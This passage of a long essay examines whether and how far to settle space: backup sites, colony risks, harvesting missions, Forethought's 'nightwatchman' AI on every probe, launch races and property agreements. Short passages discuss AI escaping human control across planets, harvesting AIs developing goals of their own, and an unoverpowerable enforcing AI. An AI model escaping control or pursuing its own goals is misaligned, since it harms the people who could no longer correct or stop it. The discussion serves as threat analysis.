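| 2 | 1 million years | 500,000 years |
| 3 | 130 million years | 990,000 years |
| 4 | 20 billion years | just under 1 million years |

Adding sites cannot reduce the risk of total loss below the risk of a shared disaster that destroys them all. Going from two sites to three roughly doubles the time to total loss, but a fourth adds less than 1 percent. After that, people gain more from preventing the shared disaster than from building more sites.

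The value of the backup copies depends on how patient people are. People with no time preference would gain enormously from living a million years instead of 1,400. At a time preference of 3 percent a year, even a perfect set of backups could raise the value of a 1,400-year life by only about 2 percent. That may still be enough to justify a few tonnes of records.

#### How far apart the sites should be

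Sites share fewer disasters if they are farther apart. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) sorts disasters by how far they can reach. Volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and asteroid impacts affect one planet, so a second site elsewhere in the solar system is enough protection. A huge solar flare could damage settlements throughout the system, and a supernova could affect several neighboring systems. If there are sites around a few stars in different directions, some should survive either event. Most of the other disasters on Stone's list spread by themselves, so distance only delays them.

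Copies stored farther away are also more out of date. At a star 100 light-years away, the newest possible record of someone on Earth is 100 years old, so the revived person would have no memory of the century since. In the outer solar system, the delay is a few hours. Living people therefore have a reason to keep most of their copies near home and a few around nearby stars, but little reason to store any on the far side of the galaxy.

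Hostile AI may be a shared disaster at any of these distances. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Ord's view that the risk from AI that escapes human control is almost completely correlated across planets, so if it affects one, it will likely affect all. The essay argues that this is doubtful because harmful information needs a recipient, and some settlements would deliberately cut themselves off. A commenter answers that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could send a killer probe, and that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in ten years. Isolation is also a poor way to protect people who live elsewhere, because a settlement that accepts no messages can't receive new copies of them. It could preserve humanity, but only old versions of those people.

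Vacuum decay would be worse still. In this hypothetical process, space itself changes to a more stable state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that probes flying apart at close to light speed could still bring the risk of extinction to zero, although most of what people valued might be lost. Olson's formula shows where they would be safe, because a new colony too far away to get a signal home is also too far away to be reached by any disaster that starts at home after its founding. Only colonies that can never help anyone at home are therefore completely protected from disasters there, and even a craft near light speed would need more than ten billion years to reach the closest of them.

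### Fortifying home

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that even an AI whose goals concerned only its home planet would have reason to gather resources from across the universe. It could use them to calculate better ways of managing the planet and to build ever stronger fortifications around it. Each layer would add less security than the last, but acquiring more resources would also take less and less effort, so the process might go on indefinitely. An AI that served only living people who stayed on Earth would have much the same reasons to gather resources.

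Olson, who quotes the passage, replies that expansion for this purpose should stop at the edge of the return region, since the returns beyond it are exactly zero. For most living people it should stop much sooner. Impatience alone doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument if each colony uses what it finds on the spot, because an owner can discount the cost of a probe launched a million years from now as heavily as its benefits. But if the material has to come home, the wait between launching a probe from the frontier and receiving its cargo grows as the frontier moves outward. At a time preference of 3 percent a year, hardly any of the value lies more than about 100 light-years away.

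The purpose of such fortifications is also unclear. They would not protect against ordinary accidents, for which copies are a better remedy, and a civilization that controls the Sun's output could already deflect any asteroid. Defences built with the resources of thousands of stars make sense only against an enemy with comparable resources, which would have to be either aliens or colonies the civilization had itself founded.

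### Defence against aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when humanity might meet expanding aliens. It starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. If life has to pass *n* very unlikely "hard steps" to reach a technological civilization, the chance that it has done so grows as the *n*th power of the time available, which favors planets around stars that last much longer than the Sun. On most assumptions, more than 99 percent of advanced life should therefore appear later than humans did.

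The proposed explanation is that "grabby" civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that arises independently has to do so early. Grabby civilizations expand fast, visibly change the space they control, and prevent others from arising there. The model has three main inputs. Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from the history of life on Earth and take 6 as their middle value. They estimate how often grabby civilizations appear by assuming that our own date is a typical one for their origin. They also infer that these civilizations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because slower ones would probably be visible in our sky.

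On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. To have an even chance of living 200 million years, a person would need a yearly death rate of about one in 290 million, far below Bostrom's rate of one in 1,400.

Even people who expected to live that long would not need to hurry. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers could cross the galaxy in about a million years, so humanity could wait 100 million years to decide and still have time to fortify every star in it. There might also be some warning. Ignoring the expansion of space, a frontier that set out from 500 million light-years away at 90 percent of light speed would arrive about 56 million years after the light from its departure.

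The model matters more to anyone who wants unlimited resources. It implies that each grabby civilization will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A sphere holding that many would have a radius of roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years at the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues assume, while the return region extends to 8.3 billion light-years. Humanity would therefore meet its neighbors long before the expansion of space stopped it.

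Researchers dispute both whether humans appeared early and how strongly the empty sky suggests that no aliens are near. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. If they are right, humans may not be early, and there is less reason to expect a deadline, but intelligent life might be more common, including nearby. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older view, partly on the grounds that it gives the simplest explanation of why we see no aliens. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that expanding machines might give off too little for us to notice, which would make an empty sky weaker evidence that no frontier is close.

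Only aliens in our own galaxy could threaten people within a few thousand years. Hanson and colleagues calculate that another quiet civilization is likely to be active in the galaxy now only if fewer than about one in 10 million such civilizations ever turn grabby. If there is one nearby, it is probably millions of years ahead of us, and a few centuries of expansion would not let us catch up. Defence against aliens is therefore a weak reason for living people to expand soon, but it is a good reason to keep searching the sky for them.

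### Why a government might forbid colonies

Colonies launched from home are a more immediate concern. Robin Hanson, the economist behind the grabby aliens model, argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a future government would want to ban them or control them tightly. Human organizations have been growing for a very long time, and Hanson expects much stronger global government within a few centuries. Such a government might limit economic competition, control population growth and stop people's values from drifting. An independent colony could undo this, because its population could grow rapidly, its values could change and its industries could outcompete those at home. Its independence would also lower the status of the central government's leaders.

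Tight control over colonies would be hard to maintain. Colonists can't wait years for permission to act, and they can't take part in government as equals without slowing it down for everyone. If even one group escaped and kept expanding, it would undo the success of controlling all the others. The chance of escape rises with the number of colonies, their distance from one another and the power of their technology, so Hanson thinks a government might forbid settlement beyond a manageable distance. This would leave humanity weaker if it ever met grabby aliens, but Hanson doubts that a danger perhaps a billion years away would affect the decision much. A commenter points out that the ban would have to be very strict, since people still escape from North Korea.

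Some of Hanson's reasons would also apply to an AI whose principals are only the people alive now. Children born in a colony would not be among its principals, yet they could come to control more industry than the principals do. For living people, a self-governing colony of new people would be a powerful outside group that they had used their resources to create. Hanson's other reasons depend on who is in charge, because ordinary people lose nothing when a ruler loses status, and some would gain from having somewhere else to go.

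#### How far a government could reach

Past empires are a rough guide to the manageable distance. Kevin Kohler, as reported by Forethought, observes that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, such as the voyage from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Light travels a quarter of a light-year in that time, which is more than 500 times the distance to Neptune but only about a seventeenth of the way to Proxima Centauri. The limit therefore includes all the Sun's planets but no other star.

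The limit could move in either direction. If people's tolerance for delay grew in proportion to their lifespans, those who expected to live 1,400 years might accept delays of about nine years, enough to include a handful of nearby stars. But if their minds ran a thousand times faster than ours, three months of subjective time would pass in a little over two hours, and Neptune would be too far away. Britain's ships carried soldiers as fast as letters, but between stars soldiers would travel much more slowly than messages, so a government could learn of a rebellion decades before it could do anything about it.

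### War between worlds

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Dark Skies* (2020), warns that colonies within the solar system could fight one another or Earth. Their most frightening weapon would be an asteroid pushed onto a collision course. Deudney also fears that the threat of attack would make governments on Earth and elsewhere more tyrannical. He concludes that people should not settle space even once they can.

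Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that the danger comes from the absence of a common government, which is already a problem on Earth. The chapter proposes an interplanetary federation modeled on the United States, which colonies would join when they were founded. Each would run its own affairs, while the federation kept the peace and protected individual rights. The federation's size would not be an obstacle, because a message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks. Crawford acknowledges the American Civil War but argues that the states would have fought more often without a union.

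This is a good answer to the claim that the solar system is too large to govern. It is less convincing about enforcement, because spacecraft arrive months or years after messages do. It also doesn't apply beyond the solar system, since even Proxima Centauri is much farther from Earth, by Crawford's own measure of distance, than Georgia was from New Hampshire.

In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres bases an argument about interstellar war on Hobbes's claim that people need a powerful state to keep them from fighting. Torres argues that no such state could govern many star systems, because messages take too long and the colonists would evolve into different species that understood one another badly. Their weapons might also be too destructive, and too varied, for threats of retaliation to keep the peace. Torres concludes that every second of delay in settling space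 is desirable.

*Thomas Hobbes in Space* doubts that distant colonies would be a danger. People fight when they want the same scarce resources or fear a neighbor, and colonies 200 light-years apart would have little to fight over. *Space settlement and the time of perils* makes a similar point about Bolivia and Bhutan, which presumably never go to war because they have so little to do with each other. It adds that a distant target would have time to prepare for an attack.

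Distance removes some motives for war but not all. A colony might attack because it feared being attacked first, and it would not need exotic weapons. A one-tonne craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as about 100 megatons of TNT, twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. But at that speed, an attack from even the nearest star would take more than 40 years to arrive. For people alive today, colonies in the solar system are the more urgent danger, and they are the ones a federation could plausibly govern.

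### Disasters that one colony could inflict on all

A colony might also destroy its neighbors by accident, or without any quarrel with them. Stone lists possible disasters that an entire galaxy might not survive. Self-replicating machines could hunt down and destroy life. "Strange matter", a hypothetical form of matter more stable than the ordinary kind, might convert everything it touched. A colony might also trigger vacuum decay, build a hostile superintelligence, travel back in time or alter the constants of physics. Many of these may be impossible, but Stone thinks the list probably contains less than half of the dangers that exist. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that someone with fully developed technology could trigger vacuum decay on purpose.

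If even one such disaster is possible, the danger grows with the number of independent societies able to cause it. Stone argues that across hundreds of millions of star systems, such a disaster eventually becomes almost certain. By an original calculation, if each of 100 million settled systems had a one in 140 billion chance of causing one each year, the combined yearly risk would be one in 1,400, which would double Bostrom's death rate for people with perfect health.

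The delays that make distant resources less valuable to people at home also protect those people from distant disasters. Nothing from a colony 1,000 light-years away could hurt anyone on Earth until at least 2,000 years after the colonists left, because the colonists have to travel there and the danger has to travel back. Someone with a time preference of 3 percent a year would hardly care about harm that far in the future. Nearby colonies matter most for safety, and they are also the most useful. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light-years. If all of them had colonies, a one-in-14-million chance of disaster from each per year would be enough to double the death rate. It would be hard to guarantee that whole societies with advanced technology would stay below that level of risk.

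One commenter replies that superintelligent AI will exist well before any interstellar civilization and will already control what people can do. Stone answers that the first mission might leave before then, though a later, faster one could probably catch up with it. Both treat good government as a condition of leaving and differ mainly over how likely it is to be in place in time.

### Harvesting without settlement

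*Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes missions that extract a star system's energy and materials, ship them home and leave no society behind. This would avoid creating rival colonies. Its author has no scientific training and spent only a couple of days on the idea, but a colleague with a background in aerospace engineering saw no reason it could not work in principle.

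The case for harvesting resources instead of founding colonies depends on whether a government can control the colonies. If no government in the solar system can govern a colony beyond the nearest few stars, a government that founds one gives away whatever the colonists use. It can choose settlers who share its values, but those values may change. A government that wants power gains nothing from a colony it can't rule, but one that wants to spread an ideology or create many happy lives has more reason to take the risk. Harvesting without settling also prevents wars between colonies.

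Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, suggested that advanced civilizations would stay compact, like city-states, and perhaps bring resources home from nearby systems instead of colonizing them. Expansion past some point would make a civilization less efficient, because information would take too long to cross it. Ćirković adds that expansion could endanger living people, because an expanding empire needs large military and colonizing forces that its rulers could turn against their own citizens.

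Harvesting has several drawbacks. Faster shipments arrive sooner but burn more of their cargo as fuel. The owners have to wait for a round trip, and their government has to last long enough to collect. Mining equipment would probably defend itself less well than an established society. A heavy cargo heading for the solar system is also a potential weapon. A million tonnes at 1 percent of light speed has the energy of about a million megatons of TNT, so people at home would have to trust whatever was steering it.

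The hardest requirement is keeping the machines under control. The proposal works best if they can copy themselves and move on to more stars, but a self-copying system that can build industry anywhere already has most of what a colony needs. Keeping settlers away removes the danger of a human rebellion, but the AI running the mines could still malfunction or develop goals of its own.

Harvesting would suit people who want to stay at home and own more. But with log utility and a time preference of 3 percent, the few stars' worth of resources that slow ships could deliver would add little to the value they get from an equal share of the Sun. Harvesting would not satisfy people who want new societies to exist, or those who want to live around another star, who have the most to gain from distant resources.

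### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) would allow settlement but require every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI with the power to enforce a short universal code. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", whose only role is to protect people from violence, theft and broken contracts. Forethought credits the idea to a supplement on space governance that accompanied the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

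Enforcement has to be local because punishment from a distance comes too late. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agree that each will use some of his resources as the other wants. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the agreement for two million years before finding out. Punishment is also impossible after someone has destroyed the universe.

The code would mainly prohibit taking others' property, destroying the universe, and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The nightwatchman would monitor large industrial projects and any new superintelligence, and would stay stronger than everyone else in the system. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. Otherwise the inhabitants could govern themselves as they liked. They could also ask it to enforce contracts with people around other stars, and it might collect taxes for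 shared purposes. Legitimate authorities could update the code, for instance by a vote. The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies and a disaster in one could no longer reach the others.

Forethought describes several drawbacks. A bad code might become permanent. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, but dangerous people will get around one that is too narrow or too easy to change. Identical nightwatchmen could all share one flaw, but using a variety of designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. The surveillance would be extensive. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

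The required reliability depends on whom the system is meant to protect. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilizations and all of the future, to be far below one. For 100 billion star systems over a billion years, that means a yearly failure rate far below one in 10²⁰ per star system. Protecting only living people requires much less reliability. A yearly rate of one in 1.4 billion per star system would keep the chance of any failure within 100 light-years to about 1 percent over 1,400 years.

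#### What it would cost living people

The first drawback is delay. Forethought suggests holding back probes until people have thought carefully about the code, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits. People at home would lose very little by waiting, because few of them gain from early settlement. People who hope to emigrate within their lifetimes would lose more.

Living people would also have to accept an AI they could not overpower. Forethought wants one in every inhabited system, which, taken literally, includes the solar system. If the builders made a mistake, people now alive would be among the first to suffer. A person with an equal share of the Sun and curvature 2 has almost nothing to gain from other stars, and might reasonably prefer a ban on colonies to even a small risk of such a mistake.

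Most of the surveillance would fall on people born later in distant colonies. An AI with a presentist principal set would give no weight to their loss of freedom, so it would tend to choose a stricter code than an AI that counted everyone's interests would. It would include a rule against astronomical suffering only if living people cared about the victims or expected their own copies to be among them, because the rule would mostly protect people who do not exist yet. Forethought leaves open who would vote on changes to the code. If only people alive at the start could vote, these biases might last as long as the nightwatchmen did.

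For people who worry mainly about attack or accident, the plan is better than a ban if the AI can be trusted, because others can leave without endangering them. It would not satisfy the government that Hanson describes, because the code would still let a colony under a nightwatchman grow without limit, adopt strange values and outcompete the industries at home. The plan also would not bring anything back, so people who wanted more fuel or power would still have to send harvesters, and those would need a nightwatchman too.

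## Rival claims, launch costs and the speed of expansion

A rule that every probe must carry a nightwatchman matters only if people have the resources to launch probes. Once they had a Dyson swarm, launches would take very little of their energy. In *Eternity in Six Hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg describe a swarm made from Mercury and estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output would send probes to every galaxy within reach.

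### The price of a launch

Armstrong and Sandberg's launchers stay behind and run on the swarm's power, so the probes need to carry fuel only for braking. A single surviving probe can settle a whole galaxy by copying itself as it spreads.

An original calculation shows why the total is so small. A kilogram moving at half the speed of light carries 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules. Suppose that one tonne has to arrive in each galaxy and that the probe brakes with an ideal fusion rocket, which means launching about 100 tonnes. If the probes kept up that speed, they could reach an eighth of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. The launches would take

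2.5 × 10⁹ galaxies × 10⁵ kg × 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J/kg ≈ 3.5 × 10³⁰ joules,

which the Sun gives off in about two and a half hours. Sending ten probes to each galaxy, in case some fail, would take about a day. Without a swarm, even the single set of launches would use all the energy that humanity now produces for 5.5 billion years.

Even a weak motive is enough to launch a swarm. If everyone alive contributed equally to the single set, each person would give up about 0.03 percent of one year's energy. One person with an equal share of the Sun's power could launch a probe to another galaxy alone, using a little over eight hours of that share. In less than ten years, they could send one to each of the 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. The energy required would deter hardly anyone, though the dangers that colonies pose to living people may be a good reason not to launch.

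### How fast and how soon

A planner who held the total view would want very fast craft. By Olson's formula, the number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of the craft's speed, so going from 50 to 99 percent of light speed raises the number from 2.5 billion to about 19 billion.

Faster launches take much more energy. A kilogram at 99 percent of light speed carries about 39 times as much kinetic energy as one at 50 percent. Braking is harder still. To stop one tonne from 99 percent of light speed, an ideal fusion rocket would need a starting mass of about 4 billion tonnes, so the planner would need something better. An ideal rocket that turned matter and antimatter into light would need a starting mass of only 14 tonnes. On the longest trips, cosmic expansion would also help slow the craft.

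Increasing the speed of expansion from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light takes 3.5 times as much energy and brings only 2.8 percent more galaxies within reach. But that is more than 500 million galaxies, so a total-view planner would probably still choose the higher speed.

The same planner would be in much less of a hurry to leave. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of those within reach. Because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the craft's speed, a craft that is faster by one part in 15 billion makes up for a year's delay. The planner should therefore keep improving the craft for as long as its speed rises by more than that each year. The reachable volume has been shrinking since the Big Bang, when light leaving this spot could eventually reach about 50 times the volume that light leaving today can.

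A planner who served only living people would ignore the three galaxies, unless some of those people wanted them for moral reasons. Speed would still have some value on short trips. A probe would reach Proxima Centauri in 4.3 years at 99 percent of light speed and in 8.5 years at 50 percent. At a time preference of 3 percent a year, the earlier results would be worth about 13 percent more. That might justify the extra energy for a lightweight probe, but not for heavy cargo. Sending hydrogen home takes about 22 times its fusion energy at half the speed of light, and about 850 times its fusion energy at 99 percent.

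#### Waiting for a better craft

Even someone who wants to arrive as early as possible may do better to wait. Andrew Kennedy argued in 2006 that if spacecraft keep getting faster, one that leaves later may overtake one that leaves today.

A simple version assumes that the best available speed is *v* now and grows at a rate *g*. A craft that leaves in *t* years for a star at distance *d* then arrives after

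t + d ÷ (v × e^(gt)) years.

The total of waiting and travel time is smallest when the trip takes 1 ÷ *g* years, where *g* is the yearly growth rate of speed. A craft that can do a tenth of light speed needs 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri. If speeds rise by 5 percent a year, the best time to leave is in about 16 years, when the trip will take 20 years. A craft leaving then arrives about eight years before one that leaves now. If speeds rise by only 1 percent a year, waiting would delay arrival, because the trip already takes less than 100 years.

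The formula breaks down near the speed of light, where there is little room for improvement. But on very long trips, even small improvements can save a lot of time. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light shortens the trip to Andromeda by about 20,000 years, so someone could spend thousands of years improving the engine and still arrive earlier. The argument for waiting depends on engines improving while nobody is using them. If engineers learn mainly by launching things, waiting slows progress.

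For a single principal, launching too early wastes a little energy. With rivals, it can mean finding someone else at the star.

### Claims on stars that nobody needs

People who have no use for distant stars may still want to own them. If anyone else wants the stars, a claim to them can be traded. A person with more energy than they could ever use might exchange a galaxy for a house by the sea or a share in medical research. A claim can also keep a rival out. Someone who controlled the 10,000 nearest stars could eventually bring overwhelming force against the Sun, so a cautious person might occupy those stars only to prevent this. The rival might see the occupation as preparation for an attack and launch too.

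Such a contest would probably begin in the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that no economy on Earth could compete with a Dyson swarm, so the swarm's owner would control the long-term future.

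Exponential growth makes a head start very valuable. Suppose two rivals double their industry every year, drawing on the same material until it runs out. A one-year lead gives the leader two-thirds of the material, and a five-year lead gives 97 percent. If industry doubled every week, a five-week lead would give the same 97 percent.

The United States may already be getting such a lead. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) considers whether SpaceX could give it around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. The advantages of going first include scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failures, and factories in space whose products don't have to be launched from Earth. But if a leader tried to shut others out, rivals could attack its launch sites and jam, hack or blind its satellites. Parrack and Davidson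 also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but not use it.

#### When a late start wins

Among the stars, the advantage of going first depends on speed. If one craft leaves *D* years before another, and their speeds are *v*₁ and *v*₂ as fractions of the speed of light, the second catches up after

D × v₁v₂ ÷ (v₂ − v₁) light-years.

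If one craft leaves at half the speed of light and another follows a year later at 99 percent, the second overtakes the first after about one light-year, before either reaches any star. With a ten-year lead, the slower craft is first to the stars within ten light-years, and the faster craft is first to the rest. If the first craft travels at 99 percent and the second at 99.9 percent, a one-year lead lasts for 110 light-years.

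Rivals should therefore leave early if they want nearby stars and travel fast if they want galaxies. Once their speeds are equal, whoever leaves first arrives first at any distance. Arriving first would be valuable because later arrivals could not easily take over an established colony. The colony would have a whole star's resources for its defence, while an attacker would have only what it could carry.

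### A frontier of settlers in a hurry

Hanson's 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* analyzes how a long race to colonize space would affect the colonists. He imagines the outer edge of a wave of colonization about a million years from now, when technology has stopped improving and nearly everyone has it. Usable resources lie in "oases", such as stars, with almost nothing in between.

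Settlers send a "seed" to an oasis, where it builds industry until growth slows and then launches more seeds. This uses up resources that nobody can quickly recover. Seeds fail more often on longer trips, so settlers cover great distances fastest by stopping often to build. Hanson also assumes that defending a colony takes fewer resources than invading one.

The settlers begin with many goals. Those who spend time or energy on anything except speed arrive later and find the best oases occupied, so they have fewer descendants at the front. After enough rounds, nearly everyone there follows close to the fastest possible strategy. They grow as quickly as they can without caring what state they leave an oasis in, and they take such risks that, on average, only one of an oasis's seeds survives to settle another. Settlers who fall slightly behind take even greater risks for a chance to catch up.

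Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that the assumptions behind the prediction will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. Forethought worries that a race of this kind would favor "locust" values, which aim only at acquiring and consuming resources, but is unsure how much of a star's energy anyone could quickly turn into extra speed. If they could turn very little of it into speed, most of the star would survive the race.

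#### Racing first and consuming later

Settlers with other goals don't have to lose such a race, because they can copy the fastest strategy until nothing is left to claim and only then use their resources for what they want. The instructions for this second stage might add a billionth to the data that a probe carries and slow it by a trillionth, which would put it a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Chance events such as a collision with dust would make much more difference.

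In an endless universe, even a tiny disadvantage would eventually decide the race, but the expansion of space ends this one after some billions of light-years. The original goals could also survive the journey, since computers can compare several copies of the same instructions and correct errors. Toward the end, settlers would have less and less reason to use resources for speed, because few unclaimed stars would remain. Patient settlers could then stop doing so well before their resources ran out.

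This reply is convincing about speed but less convincing about what happens afterward. The settlers would need the self-control to stop racing at the right time, and they would have to keep their stars. If neighbors kept threatening them, they might have to put all their resources into weapons and never reach the second stage.

Hanson's model also conflicts somewhat with the launch plan in *Eternity in Six Hours*. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in one trip, while Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would go straight from home to distant galaxies. If such direct trips are possible, each galaxy is one generation of probes away from the solar system, and selection has little time to change the settlers' goals before they arrive. Selection could still act within a galaxy, as a probe's descendants spread through billions of stars.

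A star that settlers start using billions of years from now is worth nothing to living people who stay at home, except as the fulfilment of a moral wish. The reply may even make a race more likely. People who believed Hanson might refuse to take part because they thought winning would destroy whatever they cared about, but people who expect to race now and enjoy the winnings later have less reason to hold back.

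### One principal, a few rivals or billions of owners

Restraint is harder to maintain than expansion because everyone able to launch a probe would have to keep agreeing not to, and a single launch would be enough to resume expansion. A civilization that stopped at the last useful colony would need, in Olson's words, "tight coherence of value over cosmic time and distance."

The table below illustrates how quickly this becomes a problem as the number of principals grows. The second column assumes that each principal has an independent 1 percent chance of ever deciding to launch. The third uses a standard economic model of contests, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In this model, *n* equal rivals together spend (*n* − 1) ÷ *n* of what the prize is worth to them.

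| Number of principals | Chance that nobody launches | Share of the prize spent on winning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 percent | None |
| 2 | 98 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.004 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 8.3 billion | Practically zero | Almost all |

A single principal has nobody to race. It can wait for better spacecraft, expand at a speed that suits its patience, or choose not to expand at all if it has enough. If it wants distant galaxies, nobody can stop it, and getting there would take very little of its energy.

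When there are a few rivals, each has more reason to hurry than a single principal would, and more than its own plans alone would give it. But rivals can watch one another and negotiate. How much they waste depends on how much they want the prize, not on its size. Two principals with curvature 2 would put almost no resources into a race for galaxies, as long as each believed the other was equally satisfied. If one suspects that the other has a linear preference, it may launch anyway out of fear.

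With billions of owners, whether anyone launches probes depends mostly on how the AI is set up. If each person has an AI that follows their instructions and controls an equal share of the Sun, someone will almost certainly launch. Even if only one person in a million wanted to expand, those 8,300 people could launch probes to all 2.5 billion galaxies by pooling their shares for about 290 years. If one AI serves everybody jointly, it can prevent private launches and behave much like a single principal. It still has to decide whether a very small minority may use its own share for something that most people don't want and may even fear.

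### Agreements that could remove the race

Living people lose little from delay, and a total-view planner loses only three galaxies a year, so nearly everyone could accept a long pause. They hurry mainly because they don't trust one another to wait.

#### Rules about property

A race to claim resources makes sense only if the first to arrive can keep them. Existing law doesn't settle who keeps them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 opens space to all states and forbids any nation to appropriate it. Wood (2026), in *Two commons, one pattern*, compares this with the old doctrine that nobody could own the sea, and observes that places belonging to everyone tend to go to whoever first arrives with the means to use them. A ban on ownership without rules for use may therefore encourage a race, because occupying a place becomes the only way to secure it.

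Governments are moving toward greater use of space. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, reports that NASA plans to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base at the Moon's south pole. On November 3, 2026, the White House declared the solar system open to development and permanent presence by American citizens. Salter suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones.

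According to Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Takes #2*, 76 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, and 13 have joined the rival International Lunar Research Station. Only five countries have landed on the Moon. A binding agreement would be easier to reach now, while so few could break it, than after billions of people could launch probes.

The most detailed plan for resources beyond the solar system is the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement would give people claims to space resources before anyone sets out, so arriving first would not entitle anyone to keep them. Nightwatchmen would enforce the claims. The supplement also warns that people who expect bargaining power to determine their shares will compete for power as superintelligence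 arrives instead of cooperating to reduce its risks.

If all the reachable galaxies were divided equally among living people, each person would get about 2.4. Most people would probably sell their shares, because someone with a time preference of 3 percent gets no personal benefit from a galaxy millions of light-years away and would value even a small payment at home more. The most patient buyers would then accumulate the claims.

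*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, an essay on LessWrong, objects to this outcome. It compares the plan to Russia's privatization in the 1990s, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few people within a decade. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, but the essay argues for banning sales altogether, on the grounds that shares determine how long people get to live. It argues that someone with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand.

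That is true only for people who run out of fuel before anything else kills them. At Bostrom's death rate, accidents would kill nearly everyone while Jupiter's hydrogen was still almost untouched. Most living people would live longer if they traded a galaxy for better safety at home. The Russian comparison is a stronger objection, because sellers might not know what their claims were worth, and concentrated ownership could give a few buyers power over everyone else.

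Both sides also consider handing out resources gradually. The supplement suggests releasing 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium, and so on. The essay would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years first and decide about each further shell later. Its first allocation would be roughly one star per thousand living people, but it would include almost everything that people with a 3 percent time preference could use.

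Gradual release has drawbacks for living people. With the same time preference, a share that arrives in a century is worth only 5 percent as much as one that arrives today. About half of today's population would die before the third release, even with perfect health at Bostrom's death rate. An AI that served only today's population would have no reason of its own to pass their shares to people born later. People could also copy themselves to collect more shares, so *Contra AI 2040* suggests counting all the copies of a person as one owner.

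Such plans also assume that ownership survives the arrival of superintelligence. A commenter replying to *On owning galaxies* agrees that this isn't obvious, but points out that AI may follow its developers' specifications, and that current alignment research doesn't aim to make AI redistribute wealth. Rules that people write into those specifications might then last much longer than an ordinary treaty.

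#### Pauses

The alternative is to agree not to launch for now. Forethought wants to delay decisions about space governance and to make new global institutions explicitly temporary. A related post, *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and put those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States joined partly because they knew the first terms would expire.

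A pause doesn't have to cover every spacecraft. Forethought notes that very slow probes, and those that can't copy themselves, pose little threat. But the pause has to take effect before anyone launches a probe that could win a race, or that carries technology capable of destroying everyone, because enforcers might never catch up with it.

People who break a pause will often have something to lose at home. If an owner living near the Sun secretly sends probes to another star, the other principals can confiscate that owner's share of the swarm long before the probes arrive. This threat works well against people who want more wealth at home, but it does not deter those who leave with the probes and may not deter someone who cares more about founding a distant society than about their own comfort.

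Launches would also become easier to hide as industry grew. Accelerating a 100-tonne craft to half the speed of light over a day would take about 800 times the power humanity uses today, but only about one part in 24 billion of the power of a complete swarm.

For a while, progress would help to enforce a pause. Hanson points out that as long as the region around Earth is growing or innovating rapidly, richer and more advanced pursuers can overrun anyone who leaves without permission. By the overtaking formula, if a craft escaped at half the speed of light with a ten-year lead, a pursuer at 99 percent would catch it about ten light-years out. Once engines stop improving, pursuers lose this advantage and whoever gets away first stays ahead, so the inspections and penalties would have to be working before then.

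## What settled space would be used for

If the only motive for settling space is the self-interest of people alive now, most settled star systems would probably have nobody living in them. The astronomical waste argument assumes instead that they would be full of happy people.

### New lives under strict self-interest

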